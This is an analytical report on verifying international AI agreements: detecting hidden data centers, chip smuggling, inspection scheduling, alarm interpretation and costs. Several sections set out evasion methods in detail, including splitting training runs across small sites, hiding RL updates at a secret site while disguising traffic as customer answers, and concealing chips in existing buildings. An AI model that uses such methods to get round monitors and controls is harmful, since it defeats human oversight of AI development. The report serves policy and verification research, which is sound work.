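Epoch AI's smuggling report lists one deal for 2,400 chips at $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, the hidden site's 10,000 chips would cost $500 million. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that governments look for surges in chip imports that declared sites don't account for, and that banks report unusual purchases of AI hardware. A single $500 million order would probably attract attention, but shell companies could equip the site through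 forty orders of 250 chips, at about $12.5 million each. Epoch AI cites a vendor who told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time.

Baker and colleagues would also collect information from suppliers of other data center equipment. This could reveal a buyer who has large chillers, transformers and network switches but no declared data center. The method works best for big, purpose-built sites, since factories and hospitals buy chillers and transformers too. A host can also avoid customs records by using domestically made chips, or older chips that it imported before monitoring began.

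### What satellites have found

Satellite studies have worked best at sites analysts already knew about. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by the company building it. On April 21, 2025, the company said the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, where xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, photographs taken from an airplane showed 35. The study concludes that satellite images work well for following construction but poorly for finding unknown data centers, and that they can't show the chips or what the chips are doing.

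Images can give a rough idea of a site's size. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, its analysts look for a combination of cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They then estimate the power of the computing equipment from the cooling:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI lowered its estimate for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from 89,000 H100-equivalents to 81,000, according to its *AI data centers updates*. That correction is nearly as large as the hidden site in the example, so a host could add the hidden chips to a known data center without making it look unusual from above.

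Epoch AI estimates that its survey of images, permits and news reports had covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity by December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably not secret, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and acknowledges that it is missing many below 100 MW. Some of Amazon's buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

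To estimate the smallest site that satellites can find, Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a single study. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote a program that classifies buildings in satellite images. It recognized every data center in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. The change has a plausible physical explanation, because smaller data centers use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings:

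| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger commercial buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or ground | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a building this small is suspicious. At 14 MW, the example site is just large enough to stand out if the host isn't trying to hide it. But a host could hide the chips in an old factory that already has cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't rule out sites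 of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the host deliberately conceals them.

Even a good classifier would leave inspectors with many buildings to check. If it wrongly flagged one building in 1,000, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false suspects. Baker and colleagues therefore propose combining images with inspections of suspect sites, including checks for hidden rooms.

Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images especially promising because heat is hard to mask. In December 2025, SatVu, a company that sells thermal images, released one that it said revealed activity inside a bitcoin mine in Texas (SatVu, 2025). Its 3.5-meter resolution is fine enough to pick out cooling systems and substations. But the mine was already well known, and mining bitcoin heats a building the same way training a model does. A host could also put a site underground or pump its heat into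 a large body of water.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied whether a host could put the whole cluster on the seabed. They estimated how much it would warm the water:

temperature rise = heat released per second / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing)

A 200 MW cluster 100 meters wide would warm the passing water by 0.3°C if the current were 0.17 meters per second and the heat mixed through 10 meters of water. Natural variation could mask a rise that small. Under the same conditions, a 14 MW site would warm the water by only 0.02°C. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of a large cluster's transformers from 5 to 20 km away, but ships and wind farms produce a similar hum.

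Maintenance is a bigger problem for the host. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. At that rate, the example run would have about 410 interruptions, and some would require a technician to replug a connector or clean a cable. The host would also need one of the few ships that can lay heavy power cables, and other countries can track those ships. Teague and colleagues therefore consider an underwater site less likely than an underground one or a building disguised as ordinary industry, where technicians can walk in.

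### Grid data and national intelligence

A local utility can easily see a constant load of 14 MW, but the load is too small to notice in national statistics, where it would be 0.003% of the total for a country that uses 500 GW on average. Local records can help inspectors find sites of around 10 MW, because few buildings use as much electricity at night as during the day. Those that do include paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Inspectors can narrow the list of possible sites by comparing it with satellite images. At 1 MW, the list also includes large hospitals and cold-storage warehouses, which makes it too long to be much use.

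Grid data is useless if the host generates its own power, or if the state helping to hide the site also supplies the data. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to produce tens of megawatts or more. A state with reactors like these could power a hidden site without connecting it to the grid.

National intelligence agencies may find a site of any size if they intercept the right message or recruit the right official. Outsiders can't say how likely this is. Intercepting a site's outside communications may reveal little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the site's internal network. Sensors that detect vibrations from cooling equipment could help confirm a suspected underground site, but someone has to place them nearby. An agency may also refuse to share its evidence to protect a source, in which case the inspector can't show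 the host any evidence for the suspicion.

### Spreading a run over distant sites

All these searches become harder if the host splits the run across sites. Each of 20 sites with 500 chips would draw only 0.7 MW, far below the size that Clymer's classifier could recognize.

The sites then have to exchange a lot of data. If the example model updates every 10 seconds, with a terabyte of corrections each time, a site needs a connection of 100 gigabytes per second. Google researchers developed a method, DiLoCo, that avoids most of this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites combine their copies only occasionally.

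Clymer (2026), in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, reviewed research on such methods and judged that occasional merging can reduce traffic at least 1,000-fold and compression at least 100-fold. Merging alone would bring the example down to 100 megabytes per second, which a commercial fiber line can carry. Applying both savings in full would bring it down to one megabyte per second, but this figure is less certain because results from smaller models may not hold for larger ones and the two savings may not combine perfectly.

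Developers have linked distant sites for AI training at both small and large scales. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect finished training a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or one five-hundredth of the example run. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had connected large AI data centers in Wisconsin and Georgia so that they could train models together. It used a dedicated high-speed network, which a host might struggle to build in secret.

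A host that split a run among several sites would probably lose some speed or quality. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that costs 30% more when split among 20 sites, and think a state that wanted to cheat could easily afford it. If the 87-day run took 30% longer, it would last 113 days.

Dividing the run among more sites also gives inspectors more chances to find one. If each of the 20 sites independently had a 10% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 88%. At 1% each, it would be 18%. Satellites and grid data probably offer little better than a 1% chance of finding a site this small, so inspectors would depend mainly on chip registries and informants.

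### Hiding only the updates

Reinforcement learning may let a host do most of the work of a hidden training run at its inspected sites. Much of this training consists of the model attempting tasks, which takes the same kind of computation as answering customers. Clymer argues that a host could use 95% of its chips to generate attempts at inspected sites and the other 5% to calculate updates to the model at a hidden site. With that split, a host with 10,000 hidden chips would have 190,000 at inspected sites. It could then train a far more capable model than the hidden chips could produce alone.

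A small share of chips might be enough to calculate the updates because most attempts add little to the model's training. Clymer cites research in which training on only the most informative attempts worked about as well as training on all of them. In 2025, Prime Intellect openly divided the work in a similar way to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. Contributors around the world generated the attempts, and a central group of chips calculated the updates.

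In an inspection, the host would also have to secretly send new weights to the inspected servers and get useful attempts back to the hidden site. Clymer assumes that inspectors limit each rack of about 100 chips to 100 kilobytes per second. He suggests that the host could split a 100-gigabyte model into 32 largely independent parts and send one part of about 3 gigabytes to each rack, which would take around eight hours. The host could disguise the outgoing attempts as ordinary answers. Existing prototypes for re-running answers tolerate mismatches in about 1% of them, so the host could send out the best 1% of its attempts.

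Both steps may be harder than this suggests. At one byte per weight, the example model takes up 500 gigabytes, so each of its 32 parts would take nearly two days to arrive. The model generating the attempts would lag well behind the one being trained. Clymer also cites an experiment in which results began to worsen when researchers kept only one attempt in 16 (about 6%). Keeping only 1% would probably slow learning further.

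His assumption that a state could hide 5% of its chips seems reasonable. He says intelligence agencies' estimates of hidden weapons have had a median error of 15%, but gives no source. Epoch AI's smuggling report supports the assumption better. Its figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Five percent of that is 100,000, a small fraction of the uncertainty about smuggled chips alone.

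### Cutting the connection to a hidden site

Clymer proposes three measures and thinks any one of them would make this scheme impractical with current training methods. Inspectors could account for more than 95% of the work or memory of the inspected chips, erase the chips' memory every few minutes, or re-run answers so accurately that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry anything else.

Accounting for 95% of the work would require better measurements than anyone has demonstrated. In the energy experiments on single chips, the lowest bound on hidden work was 5.9% of capacity, and uncertainty about utilization can allow much more. Accounting for memory looks more promising because it doesn't depend on how efficiently the host's engineers work. The inspector has each chip fill its spare memory with random data generated from a seed, then asks for randomly chosen pieces. If the data takes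 long enough to regenerate, a chip can answer in time only by keeping it, which leaves no room for a second model. This works only if the inspector knows about all the memory in the server, including any the host has concealed.

Repeatedly erasing memory would destroy a secret model before it finished arriving. But Clymer calculates that inspectors would have to clear more than 99.99% of a rack's memory each time, and he doubts this is practical on hardware the inspectors don't fully understand. Customers would also have to wait while the declared model reloaded. Reducing mismatches from 1% to 0.01% seems more achievable, since some systems can already repeat answers bit for bit. The host would have to use such a system on all the inspected servers.

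These measures work only if the inspector sees all the data going in and out. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers how to stop a host from sending data around the monitored cables. It concludes that shielding, sensors and surprise inspections could limit unmonitored traffic to a few kilobits per second, with parts that cost less than 1% as much as the cluster. At five kilobits per second, the 3-gigabyte part would take 56 days to arrive instead of eight hours. A model with 70 billion weights would take more than three years. The paper's conclusion comes from three weeks of research, and nobody has yet tested the design against a determined host. The limit also doesn't apply to the monitored cables, where the host could still disguise attempts as customers' answers.

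Clymer first called it an open question whether inspectors could introduce such measures quickly. In a later edit, he said he now thought they could and expected prototypes of some within months. He was most confident about accounting for memory and re-running answers. Those two seem the best candidates, but inspectors would need to apply them at every large site that answers customers' queries, even if the host had never declared any training there.

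The training record could be another obstacle. If an agreement required a committed training record for every model that the host loads onto inspected servers, weights from a hidden site would have no valid record. The host would have to conceal the model itself as well as the data going in and out.

A host could still collect genuine answers from its declared model and use them to train a different model at the hidden site. An inspector who re-ran the requests would get the same answers, and the declared model would have a valid record. The hidden model would learn from the declared model's answers instead of its own attempts, which would probably limit how far it could surpass the declared model. An inspector could search the request log for internal accounts that send millions of programming or mathematics problems, but developers also send problems in bulk for ordinary testing and research.

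## Planning the visits and weighing the results together

An inspectorate could not search every request log, re-run every training segment and interview every engineer at every site, so it has to decide when to visit, how to divide its effort among the checks, and what to conclude when only some of them flag a problem.

### How much warning the host gets

Deceptions vary in how long they take to prepare. A host can pause a forbidden training run within minutes, because it can restart the run later from the last checkpoint, but installing 2,500 replica servers or teaching 40 engineers a cover story takes weeks.

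| Arrangement | Warning | What the host can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Announced visit | About eight weeks | Install replicas, coach staff, prepare a substitute model, stage a short decoy run |
| Short-notice visit | 72 hours or less | Pause a run, edit logs, send some engineers away, load a substitute model it already has |
| Random visit without notice | The walk from the gate to the racks | Pause a run and start a lawful job |
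| Permanent presence | None, once inspectors have moved in | Learn the inspectors' habits, or move the violation to another site |

A surprise visit doesn't stop the host from pausing a training run, so the inspector still needs meter readings from before the visit. Surprise is more useful against slow preparations, because a host that doesn't know the date has to keep up a staged performance all year rather than for two weeks.

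A permanent team gives the host the least warning, but it is expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Thirty inspectors, the number at Votkinsk, would cost $15 million a year if they were paid at the bottom of the engineers' range. That seems reasonable for a site with $1 billion worth of chips, but not for hundreds of smaller sites.

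Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend continuous remote monitoring, with visits as a backup. In their data on 33 arms control treaties, international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. But the equipment for monitoring AI chips is mostly unproven. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technical tools that aren't ready, so an early agreement would probably need more people on site than a later one.

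### What surprise visits found in other industries

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long inspected American drug factories without notice, but it used to announce foreign visits up to 12 weeks ahead. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warned that this might give manufacturers time to fix problems. It also noted that FDA investigators relied on translators the factories provided.

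From January 2014 to August 2015, the FDA cut the notice for inspections in India to one business day or less. A congressional committee credited this program with exposing widespread misconduct, including falsified quality records, in a letter quoted in Madhyamam's *Concerns raised by US Congress panel over effectiveness of FDA inspections*. But the FDA had chosen factories that it already suspected, so nobody can tell how much of the misconduct an announced visit would have found. According to GAO, the FDA ended the program partly because it lacked a sufficient protocol and criteria for evaluating the results.

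A pilot that began in March 2022 has a better design. In India and China, the FDA compares visits on 72 hours' notice or less, sometimes under an hour, with visits announced at least eight weeks ahead. It plans about 250 of each. By May 2024 it had begun 110 unannounced and 32 announced inspections, GAO reported, and officials expected the final evaluation to take several years. The FDA decided to expand unannounced foreign inspections in May 2025 anyway. It reported in *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025) that inspectors found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign firms had advance warning, which suggests that weeks of notice don't let a factory hide everything.

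Raw rates of serious findings can mislead. In fiscal year 2021, 30% of FDA drug inspections received the most serious classification, compared with 13% in 2019. Surprise visits can't explain the increase, because the FDA had announced every inspection since July 2020. During the pandemic, it concentrated on suspicious factories. Emily Cuddy and colleagues found that the factories inspected in that period were nearly twice as likely to have a bad record (reported in Eglovitch, 2023, *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says*).

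Finnish food inspections allow a direct comparison of announced and unannounced visits. Inspectors grade businesses from A to D. *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments* found that 16.2% of unannounced inspections ended in a C, compared with 6.5% of announced ones. The gap was widest for problems a manager can fix in a day. Low grades for displaying the last inspection report were 11.7 times as common on unannounced visits, low grades for hygiene in storage areas 9.2 times, and low grades for staff clothing 7.8 times. Dairies were an exception, with slightly more A grades on unannounced visits. The study was observational, so the gap may partly reflect inspectors choosing to surprise businesses they distrusted.

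In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou avoided that problem by studying a fixed calendar. Many American air monitors take a reading only every sixth day, and the government publishes the dates in advance. Using satellite measurements, which also cover the days in between, Zou found that this predictable schedule was enough to produce a small difference, with particle pollution near the monitors about 1.6% lower on monitored days.

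An AI host resembles both the polluter and the food business. It can pause a run on known inspection days and lose little except time. If inspectors come for two announced days a month, a 90-day run finishes about six days late. The host can also tidy its logs quickly. It can't as easily change things that take months to build, such as the number of chips on site, a long series of checkpoints or the memories of several hundred employees. Inspectors should therefore use surprise visits mainly to check things the host can alter quickly, and can announce visits to count chips or re-run old segments. They would still need to guard against replicas at an announced count, for instance with the timed computing test.

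The FDA's experience also shows how travel arrangements can reveal a visit in advance. The FDA used to involve Indian factories in arranging visas and hotels, and stopped after the 2014 program. Inspectors of AI sites would need visas valid for the whole year and lodgings that the host doesn't book. For safety, the FDA sends two investigators on each unannounced pilot visit, where it usually sent one before. Pink Sheet's *FDA Pilot Finds That Advance Records Yield More Inspection Findings* reports that in another FDA trial, obtaining records before a visit led to more findings but not to quicker inspections. Inspectors of AI sites can get this benefit without revealing a date by requiring the host to submit records and commitments every week.

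### Why random dates beat a timetable

Mathematicians began to study the timing of visits for arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a model of an inspector who checks whether someone is keeping a legal obligation that they may have an interest in breaking. According to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), the inspector in Dresher and Kuhn's early work had fewer visits than there were periods to cover, and the other side could count the visits.

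The smallest such game has two months and one visit. Suppose a forbidden job takes one month, and an inspector who visits during that month always finds it. The host scores 1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one, and 0 for obeying the rules. If the inspector always comes in the first month, the host cheats in the second and scores 1.

Now suppose the inspector comes in the first month with probability p and otherwise in the second. If the host cheats in the first month, its expected score is:

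(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

If the host waits, it can see whether the inspector has come. With probability p the visit is over, and the host cheats safely for a score of 1. Otherwise it knows the visit is still ahead and behaves, for a score of 0. The expected score from waiting is therefore p. The inspector limits the host most by choosing p so that the two options have equal expected scores, which gives p = 1/3. The host's expected score falls from 1 to 1/3, although the inspector makes no more visits than before.

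The host's remaining advantage comes from being able to count visits. An inspector can remove it by tossing a coin each month to decide whether to visit, which still means one visit on average. The host then can't use the first month to predict the second, and cheating in either month has an expected score of zero. However, the inspector must have enough staff to visit in both months.

A long run gives the inspector more chances. If there is a 10% chance of a visit each week, a run of 13 weeks has a 75% chance of at least one. If each visit independently has an 80% chance of exposing the run, the overall figure is 66%:

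1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.8)^13 = 0.66

This assumes that the host can't use the same disguise successfully every time.

Inspectors should publish the probability of a visit but keep the dates secret. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes the advantage an inspector gains by announcing a strategy and committing to it. Without a commitment, visits to a host that seems honest look like a waste of money, and the host can expect the inspector to cut them. An agreement could prevent this by funding the visits in advance.

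The host may also want proof that the inspector drew the dates fairly. At the start of the year, the inspector could commit to a secret random number, and the host could then supply its own number. A public formula combines the two into a list of dates that only the inspector can calculate. When the inspector reveals the secret number at the end of the year, the host can check the whole list.

### How likely detection has to be

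Let G be what the host gains from a violation that nobody detects, and L what it loses if the inspector catches it, both compared with obeying the rules. If p is the chance of detection, cheating doesn't pay when:

(1 − p) × G − p × L < 0, or p > G / (G + L)

If the loss is four times the gain, a detection chance above 20% is enough to deter the host. If the two are equal, the inspector needs more than 50%. A host that believes a secret model would give it a decisive advantage over its rivals may value the gain at nine times the loss, and then even 90% isn't enough.

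The penalty deters only if the host expects to suffer it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to demand special inspections of a suspected violator with a powerful patron. If a host sees only an even chance of losing 4G after detection, its expected loss is 2G and the threshold rises from 20% to 33%.

False alarms weaken deterrence too, because an honest host may also pay the penalty. If that happens with probability a, the condition becomes:

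p > (G + a × L) / (G + L)

With L = 4G and a = 10%, the threshold rises from 20% to 28%. Inspectors can avoid most of this increase by confirming an alarm before anyone imposes a penalty.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies similar reasoning to a pause in AI development between two rival countries. In Gan's example, each country scores 2.5 if both comply. A country that secretly advances scores 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond, but 1.0 if the rival finds out in time and both return to racing. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it goes unanswered and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught in time is below about 32%. The scores are illustrative, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide some of the values behind them.

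At that threshold, 68% of attempts would still succeed. The agreement relies on countries deciding not to try, and a country that misjudges its chances could do great damage.

Gan's main point is that a country must discover cheating while it still has time to respond. In Gan's example, a follower that starts to cheat at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. Computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that starts a year later needs 8.6 months, and one that starts two years later needs 5.7. To keep the chance of detection at 32%, the expected rate of findings must rise from 0.032 a month to 0.067 over those two years. Neither country would pay for more than 0.056, and the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months.

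Under these assumptions, a visit schedule that deters cheating in the first year can be too infrequent to deter it in the third. An agreement could specify from the start that visits will become more frequent. Stopping 90% of attempts instead of 32% would take 0.19 findings a month even at the beginning, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

### The host's easiest route

All these formulas use a single detection chance, but a host can choose how to cheat. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors would detect a falsified training record 90% of the time, an undeclared run on known chips 80% of the time and a hidden site 30% of the time. A host that wants to avoid detection will build the hidden site, so the chance of catching it is 30%. Better re-running might raise the figure for falsified records to 99%, but the host would still build the hidden site and the chance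 of catching it would stay at 30%. Spending the same money on chip registries and informants might double the chance of detecting the hidden site.

Baker and colleagues argue that the easiest of their four verification subgoals to defeat determines the strength of the whole system. They add two qualifications. A host might accept a greater risk of detection because the safest route costs too much, and a hidden site costs far more than editing a job log. A host might also combine small violations on several routes, which could make detection either more or less likely.

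In the illustration, each route's detection chance is above the 20% threshold that applies when the loss is four times the gain. If the loss only equals the gain, the threshold rises to 50%, and only the hidden site falls below it. The inspector should therefore improve the search for hidden sites until its detection chance passes the threshold, rather than perfect a check that already deters.

In practice, nobody knows these percentages. One way to estimate them is to pay a team to stage violations at a test site and see how many the inspectors find. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs and adversarial testing of this kind. The results would be most useful if the team could choose how to evade detection, as a host would.

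### Checks that fail together

Several checks on the same route can make up for each other's weaknesses. If three checks each independently miss half of all violations, all three will miss the same violation only 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). But if all three use the same data from the host, one forgery may defeat them all. They could then all miss the same half of violations, which would make them no better than a single check.

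Many cases fall between these extremes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the host has successfully forged the shared data, in which case every check fails, and that otherwise the checks are independent. The chance of missing the violation is:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 30%

Adding more checks that use the same data can never bring this below 20%. Getting the data from another source can.

| Shared input | Checks that fail together if it is false | A separate source |
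|---|---|---|
| Number of chips on site | The chip-hour account and the electricity expected from it | A timed computing test; foreign makers' sales records |
| Job log | Sampling of experiments; interview questions drawn from the log | The inspector's own sealed meters |
| Staff list | Interviews and employees' checks of the declaration | Payroll, door records and research publications |
| Chips used for re-running | Tests of training segments and of customers' answers | Chips from another country's supplier |

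Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover every subgoal. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. The other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Whistleblower programs and interviews, however, both depend on the same employees' willingness to talk, so a host that frightens its staff weakens both, and an inspector who counts them as separate evidence will be too confident.

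### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that 5% of hosts stage what they show inspectors, and that an inspection raises an alarm for 80% of these hosts and for 10% of honest ones. In 1,000 inspections, the average results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 alarms, only 40 come from staged inspections, so the chance that a host with an alarm is cheating is about 30%. Without an alarm, the chance is 10 in 865, or about 1%. A host with an alarm is about six times as likely to be cheating as it was before the alarm, but it is still more likely to be honest.

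An alarm multiplies the odds of staging by 8, which is the check's 80% detection rate divided by its 10% false alarm rate. A second alarm, from an independent check with the same error rates, raises the chance of staging from 30% to 77%, and a third raises it to 96%. If the second check finds nothing, the chance drops to about 9%. Repeating the same check on the same data would justify a much smaller change, because whatever caused one false alarm may cause another.

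The answer also depends on the starting figure of 5%, which is a guess. One alarm raises a 1% starting chance of staging to 7%, and a 20% starting chance to 67%. Two governments could therefore read the same alarm very differently, so inspectors should report how strongly each result favors staging and let each government apply its own starting figure.

A clean result can also be less reassuring than the table suggests. The 80% detection rate may describe a host that cheats at the inspected site, but a sensible host would choose a route that is harder to detect. If inspectors would detect that route only 30% of the time, with the same false alarm rate, a clean result lowers the chance of staging from 5% to 3.9%.

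### Responding to an ambiguous result

With a 30% chance of staging, an immediate penalty would hit an honest host about seven times in ten. Doing nothing would let three in ten continue. The best response at this stage costs an honest host little and yields new evidence. Baker and colleagues list several steps of increasing severity, which fit the figures above:

| Evidence so far | Chance of staging | Response |
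|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 30% | Preserve the evidence, ask for an explanation and run an independent check |
| One alarm, then a clean independent check | 9% | Close the question, but visit more often for some months |
| Two independent alarms | 77% | Investigate the suspicious chips, staff or records closely, and demand access that the agreement normally forbids |
| Three independent alarms | 96% | Stop the chips and refer the case to the governments that enforce the agreement |

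The inspector should preserve evidence before asking the host for an explanation, because asking reveals what the inspector has noticed. Within hours, the inspector should take fingerprints of the relevant logs and seal the racks or meters involved. The host then needs a deadline to respond, or it can finish the run while both sides exchange letters. Baker and colleagues cite earlier arms control research that recommends a permanent commission of experts to settle such questions. The commission could also recognize recurring innocent causes, such as a faulty meter.

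A close investigation might mean re-running ten times as many segments or interviewing everyone on a shift. Nuclear inspectors sometimes respond to ambiguous findings by remeasuring a facility's entire stock of material, which is slow and expensive. The equivalent for AI would be recounting and testing every chip on the site. Honest hosts would have a reason to keep good records, because good records make such an investigation less likely.

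Inspectors may need to stop the chips earlier if a dangerous run could finish within days. At $2 per chip-hour, a rental price Baker and colleagues use, stopping 20,000 chips costs the host about $1 million a day. With a 30% chance of staging, a pause is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent is more than about 2.3 times its cost (0.7 / 0.3). For a week's pause, that threshold is roughly $16 million. This is small compared with the possible harm from a model that an agreement forbids, though a pause stops only the chips the inspector knows about.

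A host might try to stay just below the level of proof each time, hiding one large violation behind many small ambiguities. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to deter this. Inspectors should also keep earlier results open and combine them, since four weak signs from independent sources can add up to strong evidence.

Some of these steps should be automatic. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that an anomaly in computing data should trigger an inspection without any state having to make an accusation. This would make an inspection less insulting to an honest host, who could see that a rule had triggered it.

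### The bill for a full deception

Suppose a host runs a decoy at the inspected site and secretly trains a model of the same size on 10,000 chips elsewhere. Chip prices and engineers' pay in this estimate come from reported figures, while the costs of the building, electricity and clerical staff are assumptions.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Second stock of chips | 10,000 at $50,000 each | $500 million |
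| Building, cooling and power equipment | 14 MW at $10 million per MW | $140 million |
| Electricity | 29 GWh at 8 cents per kWh | $2 million |
| Decoy run | 21.6 million chip-hours at $2 | $43 million |
| Accomplices | 200 people at $1 million for a year | $200 million |
| Shell companies and forged purchase records | 20 people at $300,000 for a year | $6 million |
| Coaching | 40 hours for each accomplice at $500 an hour | $4 million |

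The total is about $900 million, a little over a third of what the customer in the Supermicro case spent on servers in two years. Most of this money may not be wasted, because the host can keep using the hidden chips and their building, which account for $640 million, and can sell access to the decoy model. If AI agents reduce the number of accomplices from 200 to 20, the host also saves about $180 million in pay. A state or a leading AI company could afford this, but smaller developers could not.

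The risk of discovery grows with time. If the host needs nine months to build the site and three to train the model, and the chance of discovery is 3% each month, the chance over the year is 31%. If the secret has to last three years, the chance is 67%. A host that would lose four times as much if caught as it would gain if it succeeded passes the 20% threshold in the eighth month, before it has trained anything. But discovery is less useful to the inspector once the run has finished, because the host already has the model and can copy it.

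Lesser deceptions cost almost nothing by comparison. Suppressing a dangerous ability before a test would take 2,100 chip-hours, costing $4,200, plus a few days of engineers' time.

Checks also cost honest hosts money. For a site with 20,000 chips and one large declared run, the first year might look like this:

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted data center | 1,000 chips at $50,000 each | $50 million |
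| Permanent inspection team | 30 people at $500,000 | $15 million |
| Storage for checkpoints | 60 petabytes at $45 per terabyte | $2.7 million |
| Power meters | 2,500 at an assumed $1,000 each | $2.5 million |
| Staff interviews | 500 people, four half-hour visits, at $500 an hour | $0.5 million |
| Re-running 60 segments | 130,000 chip-hours at $2 | $0.3 million |

This comes to $71 million, or about 7% of the price of the site's chips. Later years would cost roughly $16 million, and several hosts could share the trusted data center. The figure excludes any slowdown from making training exactly repeatable, which could easily cost more than everything in the table. It also excludes false alarms. With four inspections a year and a 10% false alarm rate, an honest host has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm each year.

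The harm from exposing secrets is harder to estimate. Gan's model includes only the resources that monitoring uses, not the possibility that transparency itself makes a country less secure. Gan cites research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare for this reason. A government might willingly pay $71 million and still refuse to let foreign inspectors learn how its best model works. Refusal would then be weak evidence of cheating, unless the agreement offered a way to run the same check without revealing the secret.
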